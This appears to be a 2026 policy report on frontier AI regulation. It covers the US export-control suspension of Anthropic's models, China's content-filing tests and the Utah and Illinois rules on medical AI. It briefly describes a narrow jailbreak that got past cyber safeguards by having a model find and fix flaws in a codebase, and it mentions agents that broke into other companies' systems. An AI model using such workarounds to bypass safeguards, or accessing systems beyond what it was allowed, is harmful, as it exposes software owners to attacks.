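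Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may choose those partners with the government.

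The state laws and the EU's AI Act determine which models they cover mainly by training computation, which a developer can calculate itself. The executive order uses measured ability, which is a closer measure of the actual danger. But the benchmark is classified, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, although press reports often described the period as a review before public release. It also notes that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long a model may stay with them. The order invokes no statute, so the administration could not lawfully have made the process compulsory.

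### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those who work at Anthropic.

The order did not apply to Anthropic's older models or to American users. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone. If an engineering firm in Ohio had 50 staff on one account, three of them on temporary visas, the order would have barred those three and allowed the other 47, but Anthropic would have seen only the account.

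### What the government feared

The ability at issue was finding weaknesses in software. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards to stop people from using it for cyberattacks, and somebody had found a way around them, called a "jailbreak". The two sides disagreed about how much the jailbreak let people do.

The public heard the administration's case mainly from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. According to the summary in Rozenshtein (2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By that account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. A senior official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and had used export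 controls only as "a last resort" (quoted in IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). In the letter itself, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead emphasised the risk that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*).

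Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which GPT-5.5 and other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic said that outside testers and the US government had helped it attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. It doubted that any company could prevent every narrow jailbreak.

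Both sides could have been describing the same demonstration. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and an attacker can use the list of repairs as a list of targets. But Sacks's phrase implies writing a working program to exploit a flaw, which goes far beyond pointing one out. The government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence and published none, so outsiders could not tell which description was right. Amazon's reported role makes the warning harder to dismiss, since Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and had little to gain from exaggerating. However, nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions.

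### How the models came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations. Lutnick wrote that negotiations had brought "significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards for security assessments, according to *Fable's return and fallout*. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against the risk Amazon's researchers had identified. Access returned on 1 July.

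MeriTalk, a trade publication, describes the technical part of the settlement as stronger safeguards against cyber misuse and the procedural part as wider cooperation with the government. The safeguards were meant to change what the models would do for a user who tried to get around the rules, but they probably left the models' underlying ability unchanged. The government wanted that ability for its own defence, and gave its own organisations Mythos 5 before anyone else.

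### A limit on capability, access or users

As worded, the letter restricted access according to who the user was. It was not a capability limit, because it did not name an ability that a model must lack and it left comparable models from other companies on sale.

| What somebody might have wanted to do on 13 June | Position under the letter |
|---|---|
| Keep both models on Anthropic's servers | Lawful |
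| Let an American employee use or improve them | Lawful |
| Let a French employee in California on a temporary visa use them | Needed a licence |
| Sell access to a hospital in Lyon | Needed a licence |
| Sell access to a US citizen in Ohio | Lawful, if Anthropic could tell who was a citizen |
| Sell access to GPT-5.5 anywhere | Unaffected |

In practice, the letter worked as a recall, which makes it a release control. With a few months' notice, Anthropic might have built identity checks and kept serving Americans, and the letter would have had a much smaller effect. The conditions for lifting it were closer to a limit on the product, because Anthropic had to make the jailbreak harder to use. But those conditions came from a negotiation with one company and gave other developers no published standard to meet.

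### Whether export law allowed it

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, without public comment. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes an order covering every foreign national in the world as unprecedented.

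The letter cited a regulation about military intelligence in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It did not explain how that regulation could justify barring civilians in other countries, such as Norway. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

More basically, using a model over the internet may not count as exporting it. Export law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would probably count as a release. But an ordinary user sends a question and receives an answer, without ever seeing the weights. Commerce explained in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release, and it has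 traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* similarly argues that the rules are designed for one party transferring an identifiable item to another, whereas anyone can use a hosted model at any time.

The government has two possible replies. The first is that access may eventually give away some of the technology through distillation, in which foreign laboratories ask a model a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers that the rules do not treat handing over ordinary finished software as a release just because people can reverse engineer it with enough effort. The second reply, which Rozenshtein suggests, is that a model's answers might count as technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon, because the rules cover information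 necessary to develop controlled items. That is a better argument, but it would support a control on dangerous answers, whereas the letter applied to the models as a whole.

Rozenshtein calls the authority plausible, while the *Harvard Law Review* essay calls it "novel and uncertain". The authority seems most doubtful when applied to ordinary users at home and abroad, who were most of the people affected. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law clearly covered such access.

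A court may never settle the question. Anthropic complied with the order and did not challenge it. One customer, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later. The 2018 Act also exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual duty to consult the public and from the ordinary route for challenging an agency in court, although constitutional claims remain possible.

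### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts.

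The government did not order OpenAI to wait, but the Center, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the export controls on Anthropic served as an implicit threat. It says a programme is not voluntary if the government punishes companies that decline its requests. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation shares this view. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), it says it correctly predicted a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" when Trump signed the order.

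A developer might ask for the government's approval before a full release because doing so is much less disruptive than losing a model already in use. OpenAI waited 12 days between its limited launch and the government's approval. Anthropic could not offer its models for 18 days, after customers had begun to depend on them.

The arrangement is more like a discretionary veto than a licensing regime. In June, a developer had no published test to pass, no deadline for an answer and no obvious place to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it "the worst version" of a licensing regime, because the government acted after release and without agreed thresholds. The evidence comes from only two companies in one summer, and the administration still describes its framework as voluntary.

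Critics also suspected that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the two were still in court over this. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against the view that it was singling out Anthropic, though it treated OpenAI far more gently. Published criteria would have helped the administration as much as its critics, because it could have pointed to the rule that Anthropic had broken.

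Anthropic itself wants a statute that lets the government block unsafe releases on the basis of technical evidence. The Center accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, and that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. It wants disclosure, access to courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule such a restriction. Several bills would write a licensing or shutdown power into law.

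### The unpublished framework

The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August. It reviewed a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller companies on 4 August, and planned to show the details only to companies that might take part (Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026)). Smaller laboratories complained about the secrecy, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). In September, a coalition asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

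The public therefore knows little beyond the outline in the executive order. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including who may read the framework, which models it covers, and whether participating developers may still share their models with foreign governments. The last point matters to the EU, which had spent months trying to get access to Mythos.

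There is a fair case for keeping the NSA's tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on a test it had seen, but that doesn't explain why the deadlines, the duties and the way to challenge a decision are secret too. The independence of the testing is also in doubt, because staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISSI, have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

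### What the SI Force has asked developers to do

In October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force whose leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its leaders warned companies against "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" after incidents. One of the leaders is building a system through which laboratories would report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

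The task force also oversees an accord that AI companies signed with Trump in September. On 3 December it agreed dates with six signatories: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out those dates.

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
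| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The White House says the controls should, among other things, ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a sensible target after a summer in which agents broke into other companies' systems. But these commitments, though they take the form of process obligations, are not legally binding. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", while Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding". A company can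 meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and no date has been set for the auditor to finish. Illinois, by contrast, will require an audit every year from 2028.

A company could ignore these requests from the SI Force without breaking any law, but the June order still gives the requests some weight because the company would know that Commerce can send another such letter.

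### A trade power used on AI

The Commerce Department's action took one letter and a few hours. No regulator acting under an AI statute has yet taken action as forceful against a frontier model. The EU can order a recall under the AI Act but has so far only asked for information, and California's proposed emergency power is still a bill.

That speed is the best argument for using export law. If a hostile state were about to get a working cyberweapon from a model, months of hearings would take too long. But export controls restrict access by nationality, which is a poor guide to who will attack a computer network. Under the letter's terms, an American criminal in Texas could have kept using Fable 5, while a security team protecting a hospital in Estonia could not. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, concludes that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders. Export controls also work best on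 a model that runs only on its maker's servers. Commerce cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and it has no comparable control over one that a Chinese company trained and runs in China.

Competition from other models is the main reason to doubt that such a control could have lasted. Anthropic argued that other public models could already find the flaws shown in the demonstration, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. If the government exempted the other models, attackers could switch to them. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could hand Chinese competitors a victory. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot keep frontier AI from spreading, although the United States can regulate AI at home.

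This argument is convincing against a permanent ban on one company's model but weaker against a short delay. If a rival needs three months to match a new model, delaying the new model's release by 30 days gives software companies that time to find and fix flaws before attackers can use it, provided defenders have access in the meantime. The executive order's plan for trusted partners could work this way. The June letter instead cut off defenders along with everyone else, after the public already had the model.

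## China's content tests and checks before launch

China checks a generative AI service before the public can use it. A company that wants to launch a chatbot has to test what the chatbot will say, report the results and complete a filing with the government. Unlike the American order of June 2026, China's system has published rules with numerical requirements.

### The filing

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the main rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (English text in AGORA). The rules forbid services from generating content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the national image, promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity, or spreads false and harmful information.

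A service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and complete a filing. That description fits almost any general chatbot. Regulators had already begun using this method on recommendation algorithms in March 2022, as the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026).

A company files with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) if it runs its own model, but only registers with a local office if it builds an app on someone else's filed model. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and 955 apps had registered, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the filing (MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026)). Filing takes two months on average in Beijing, officials said in GMT8 Press' *The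 average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

A company cannot lawfully launch its service until the filing is complete, so filing works as a release control. It is hard to tell how strict the control is, because the CAC publishes completed filings but not the number of services it turned away.

*人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first phase of an enforcement campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. That is over six times the number of services and apps on the two registers at the end of October, so many of these products had presumably launched without filing.

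### What a model must refuse, and what it must answer

TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published a test method in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654, took effect on 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The figures below are the same in both.

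| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 by hand, and 1,000 by software | At least 90 percent of answers free of all listed risks |
| Forbidden questions | At least 500 | At least 300 | The model refuses at least 95 percent |
| Ordinary questions | At least 500 | At least 300 | The model refuses at most 5 percent |

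The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The others cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive uses such as medicine.

The ordinary questions test whether a model refuses too much, since a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on the forbidden questions but be useless. They must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a general chatbot cannot comply by refusing to discuss China at all.

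Suppose a company tests a new chatbot three times, retraining it in between. The results here are invented.

| Test | Needed | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers, out of 1,000 | 900 or more | 931 | 948 | 935 |
| Forbidden questions refused, out of 300 | 285 or more | 279 | 297 | 288 |
| Ordinary questions refused, out of 300 | 15 or fewer | 6 | 27 | 12 |
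| Outcome | | Fail | Fail | Pass |

On the first attempt, the chatbot answers 21 forbidden questions, six more than allowed. The company trains it to be more cautious, but the second version refuses harmless questions, such as which dynasty followed the Ming. The third version passes, although it still answers 12 questions it should have refused and gives 65 answers that contain a listed risk.

Chance has some effect on the result when 300 questions are sampled. A model that would refuse 94 percent of all possible forbidden questions, and so should fail, would still pass roughly one time in four. The company's choices probably affect the result more, because it writes the question banks and, under TC260-003, may carry out the whole assessment itself. Responsible managers, including the company's legal representative, must sign the report, which gives them a personal reason not to allow a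 bank of 500 easy questions.

### A performance standard with soft edges

These tests are a performance standard. A service with 279 refusals that needs 285 can't pass by improving its paperwork, so the tests constrain what a service will do more directly than a duty to document its risks does.

The standard also requires the model itself to pass, because it defines model-generated content as what the model produces before any other processing. A company therefore can't reach the 90 percent mark by adding an output filter to a model that produces too much unacceptable content. In the EU, by contrast, an effective output filter can help an image editor comply with the ban on generating intimate images.

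In other respects, GB/T 45654 is looser than TC260-003. It keeps the 90 percent requirement in its main text, but the 95 and 5 percent figures, which were requirements in TC260-003, are now in an appendix marked "for reference". The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended rather than compulsory. Its practical force comes from the filing, which it was written to support. CSET, which translated the standard, questions how enforceable its stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

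Many of the other requirements concern the company's processes. The company needs complaint channels, staff who monitor the service, and a library of at least 10,000 keywords that it updates every week.

### Ability, behaviour and downloadable models

The tests limit behaviour rather than ability, because refusal training usually leaves most of what a model has learned in place.

The rules on training data come slightly closer to limiting what a model can do, because a model can't recite a banned text it wasn't trained on. A company must reject a data source if more than 5 percent of a sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, and at least 96 percent of 4,000 hand-checked items must be clean. But the filter targets forbidden content, so it would let through a chemistry textbook or a manual on network security.

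The difference between ability and behaviour matters most once people can download a model. Suppose the company in the example publishes its chatbot's weights after passing the test. A programmer in Chengdu could retrain the model to stop refusing and use it privately without filing anything, because the 2023 rules cover only services offered to the public. If the programmer put the altered model on a public website, the rules would apply and the model would have to pass the test. The rules would not apply to a programmer in Lisbon with no users in mainland China.

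Phones are an intermediate case, because the model runs on the customer's device but the provider can still reach it. GB/T 45654 requires the provider to activate the service through official channels, screen its output on the device and keep safety logs. When the phone connects to a network, the provider must update the keywords and security settings. Three of the 133 services that completed the filing in September and October were phone services, according to the CAC's latest notice. None of these checks apply to an unofficial model that a phone owner installs.

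### Companions

Binding rules on human-like companion services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that provide continuous emotional interaction and exempt everyday tools such as tutoring bots, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

The strictest provision bans virtual partners, virtual family members and similar intimate services for minors. This prohibits a use, since the same software remains lawful for adults. Unlike the EU's ban on exploiting vulnerability, it doesn't depend on significant harm. Providers must also offer separate modes for different age groups and get a parent's consent for users under 14. They may not pass users' interaction data to third parties (GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026)).

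The final rules are less strict than the December 2025 draft in some places. The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation in a crisis, such as when a user talked of suicide. The final rules instead require "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. A company with millions of users would have struggled to keep enough trained people on call, but the change removed a fairly valuable protection for users in crisis.

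On the day the rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba were due to close the feature that let users create personalised agents in Doubao and Qwen, two of China's largest chatbots. Ma and Zhang report in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (2026) that Doubao users were told the reason was "product adjustment". An analyst they interviewed thought the companies wanted to prevent abuse and spend less on a business with little commercial promise. The South China Morning Post's headline in Chen (2026), *Are we human?*, links the closures to the new rules.

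The timing strongly suggests that the rules played a part. If so, their effect went beyond what they banned, because adults lost the feature too. Checking every user's age and every user-made character may have cost more than the feature earned.

### Agents

China has no binding law specifically for AI agents. An agent offered to the public has to complete the same filing as a chatbot, but the tests examine the text, images, audio and video that a model produces. An agent that wrongly deletes a customer's inbox could still pass if the content it produces is acceptable.

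The rule in GB/T 45654 that comes closest to limiting what AI systems can do covers sensitive settings. A provider whose service is used for public security, "social governance" or critical infrastructure must have protective measures that suit the risk. This could cover an agent in a government office, but the standard doesn't list actions the agent may not take.

China's measures on agents are mostly guidance. Its cybersecurity authorities issued several warnings in early 2026 about OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. TC260 then published a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats, such as unauthorised use of tools, and proposes eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China. The report's suggested measures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. In September the government issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of principles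 that covers agents, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

A national standard from June covers how agents connect to one another and gives them digital identities (Cao, *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (2026)). An identity would help an investigator find out whose agent emptied someone's inbox, but it wouldn't prevent the agent from doing it.

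Companies have also signed two pacts, neither of which is law. In July, Baidu and other firms signed one on agents and personal data (TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026)). In November, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi joined a wider "self-discipline convention" led by a state research institute (ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026)). Its eight measures cover security, user protection and faster adoption of agents in industry.

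Courts may put more pressure on developers than any of these documents do. Under an Opinion from the Supreme People's Court, somebody harmed by generative software must show that the provider was at fault. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, the official commentary adds that greater autonomy raises the duty of care on developers and providers. The owner of the deleted inbox would therefore have a better case against the agent's maker if the agent was designed to act alone than if it was designed to ask first.

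### Models the public never uses

Zou and Zhang's *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* examines the 2023 rules, which cover services offered to the public but not research or internal business use. A Chinese laboratory could train a model that breaks into bank networks and keep it for its own research without having to file it or run content tests.

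Even for public services, the 31 risks don't name help with malware or biological weapons. A chatbot that explained how to make a bomb would presumably fail the tests for terrorism or danger to health, but nothing requires the company to measure how capable the model is in these fields. TC260-003 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons, but GB/T 45654 doesn't include that passage.

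One binding rule applies to AI research itself. Measures issued in April 2026 require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they begin, and certain high-risk projects also need a further expert review. AI Safety in China expects the effect to depend on details that regulators have yet to write. As they stand, the measures require a review process, and the proposing institution's own committee is the first to review a risky project.

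### Whether the focus is changing

President Xi Jinping spoke of AI "loss of control" at the World AI Conference in July 2026. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* says this was Xi's first known mention of that risk specifically about AI, but doubts that it shows concern about AI systems pursuing their own goals. "Control" has meant many things in Chinese policy, including political control and a preference for domestic technology.

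Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after the same conference, is more sceptical. It finds that Chinese authorities still care mainly about content and information security, and that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter. It expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress, and sees better prospects for cooperation on stopping people from using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

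Officials' concerns seem to be widening since then, but the binding tests are still about content. In September *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, reported that the regulator had flagged both loss of control and biological risks. By November officials were planning safety standards from development to deployment, partly out of concern that AI could escape human control, according to the news digest AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which gives no timetable.

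How the government treats downloadable models will show how far it is prepared to go in limiting what AI can do. Chinese companies have good commercial reasons to release these models, since free models attract attention, talent and overseas customers (Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*). But the models are getting better at hacking. The Chinese developer Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). It delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*), although no content test required it to.

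In July, Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models, much like those the United States had just used against Anthropic (FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026)). By late October, Concordia AI was describing new controls, which it did not think meant the end of open weights. The Jamestown Foundation thinks the government may sort open-weight models into tiers by risk (*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*). Export controls alone would still let a Chinese company build and keep a model of any ability.

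A general AI law could go further, but China doesn't have one yet. Merits & Tree report that the state planning agency called in July for faster work on one, although two articles in state media had argued in April that such a law would be premature or unwise. Three groups of legal scholars have published their own drafts, which have no legal force. The latest, from Nanjing University, would treat some systems as high-risk because of what they can do. The abilities it lists include mass dissemination, automated decision-making and social mobilisation, but not hacking.

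## Rules on what an AI may do in medicine and therapy

Utah requires a licence to prescribe drugs, so software that prescribes on its own would ordinarily break the law. The state now lets a few companies' AI systems prescribe under contracts that list what each system may do. Illinois, by contrast, has barred AI from giving therapy. Both states' rules address a licensed profession rather than AI in general, and Utah's contracts limit what an AI system can do much more directly than most AI statutes do.

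### Utah's contracts

Since 2024 Utah has run a sandbox, a programme for testing AI products that existing rules would block. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox*, a company signs an agreement with the office and with the agency that regulates its field. The agreement adjusts a specific rule, limits the scale of the test and sets the safeguards. It lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice.

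The first medical agreement, signed in October 2025, was with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. A patient proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle. The software reads the label and checks a prescription database. If her doctor has since changed the dose, it passes the case to a physician. Otherwise it asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to her pharmacy, marked as AI-generated. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes this procedure. Despite its title, all the parties signed it.

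Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because its AI starts new treatment. Patients upload photos of their faces, and the software assesses their acne and chooses a prescription. The details below come from the Doctronic agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and KSL's interview with Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

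| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days | Diagnose mild to moderate acne in adults and prescribe for it |
| Permitted drugs | A list of 192, from which the state later removed two | Low-risk drugs for the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid |
| What it may not do | Start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance | Prescribe oral drugs, including isotretinoin, or treat minors, severe cases, or pregnant or breastfeeding patients |
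| First stage: physicians approve in advance | 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs | 100 patients |
| Second stage: physicians review every decision afterwards | The next 1,000 patients | About 500 patients |
| Last stage: physicians check a sample | 5 to 10 percent each month | At least 10 percent each month |

(Becker's Hospital Review reported a weekly sample for Nolla's last stage.)

Both companies have to meet these limits through how their products behave, not just through paperwork. Each product must stop and hand the case to a person when it involves an excluded drug or patient, which the office calls a "hard stop". The contracts limit what the product does rather than what the underlying model can do, since the model may still contain a great deal of information about opioids. Doctronic's renewals also pass through a pharmacist, who can refer any of them to a physician. That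 check works even if the software fails, because the software can't dispense the pills.

### What would widen or end the permission

A company moves to lighter supervision by showing that its AI makes the same decisions as physicians. The Doctronic agreement lists the measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. For pilots like Nolla's, the office requires at least 95 percent agreement and no missed hard stops across hundreds of cases. Two physicians must independently approve each prescription in the first stage.

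A 95 percent pass mark is better than none, but it counts a needless refusal and a dangerous approval as the same kind of disagreement. The number of cases is also small. If reviewers find no missed hard stops in 300 cases, they can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 100. At that rate, the software would wrongly treat 100 of every 10,000 patients.

The state has tightened Doctronic's terms since the launch. Originally, the AI could stop seeking physicians' prior approval after 250 prescriptions of any kind, so renewing blood-pressure drugs could have qualified it to renew antidepressants without that approval. Now each group of drugs has to qualify separately. If the groups match the nine classes in the drug list, physicians will have to approve 2,250 prescriptions before the AI can renew every drug on the list without prior approval.

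Permission can also shrink or end. In pilots like Nolla's, the company must report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. The state can cancel any agreement at any time, for any reason. Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and continuing it required a new decision by the office.

Both companies want to expand their services. Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that they hoped to add new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics. Fadul mentioned adding patients as young as 13, urinary tract infections and influenza, and said Nolla was exploring birth control. Each contract covers only the services described in it, so even after good results, the state would have to agree to new terms in writing.

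### Who answers for a mistake

A licensed physician's name appears on every prescription, and patients can still sue. The company must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or insure itself. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm.

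In the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on professional conduct against a physician who is merely the named prescriber and never deals with the patient, although the office's FAQ describes the licensing standards for responsible professionals as "untouched". The patient could sue that physician over a renewal, but the state would take no action against the physician's licence over the same renewal. This is fair to a physician who never saw the case, but it makes naming a physician on the label a weaker safeguard than it appears.

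In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions. State officials declined, chiefly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That reason addressed the immediate safety concern, but not the objection to the pilot's last stage, when physicians will not see most renewals. The board has since set up a working group that reviews new proposals.

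Early results are reassuring but limited. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. An outside team had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctronic's proposal cites a study, co-written by its founders, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care cases. Those cases involved new complaints, so the study offers little evidence of whether the AI will notice that a long-standing prescription has stopped working.

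The system also depends heavily on what patients remember. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to health records from a patient's regular provider, according to its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The reliance on memory matters because the list includes drugs that are not mild, such as antidepressants, hormones and anticlotting agents (Aaron and Robertson, *The First AI Drug Prescriber*, 2026).

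Utah can waive only its own rules, so the pilots also depend on the Food and Drug Administration not blocking them. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

### Illinois and the word "therapy"

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act took effect in August 2025. It forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Even a licensed therapist may not let AI make therapeutic decisions independently, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect their emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

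Therapists may still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, and for keeping notes. If they record or transcribe a session for this purpose, the client must consent in writing. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.

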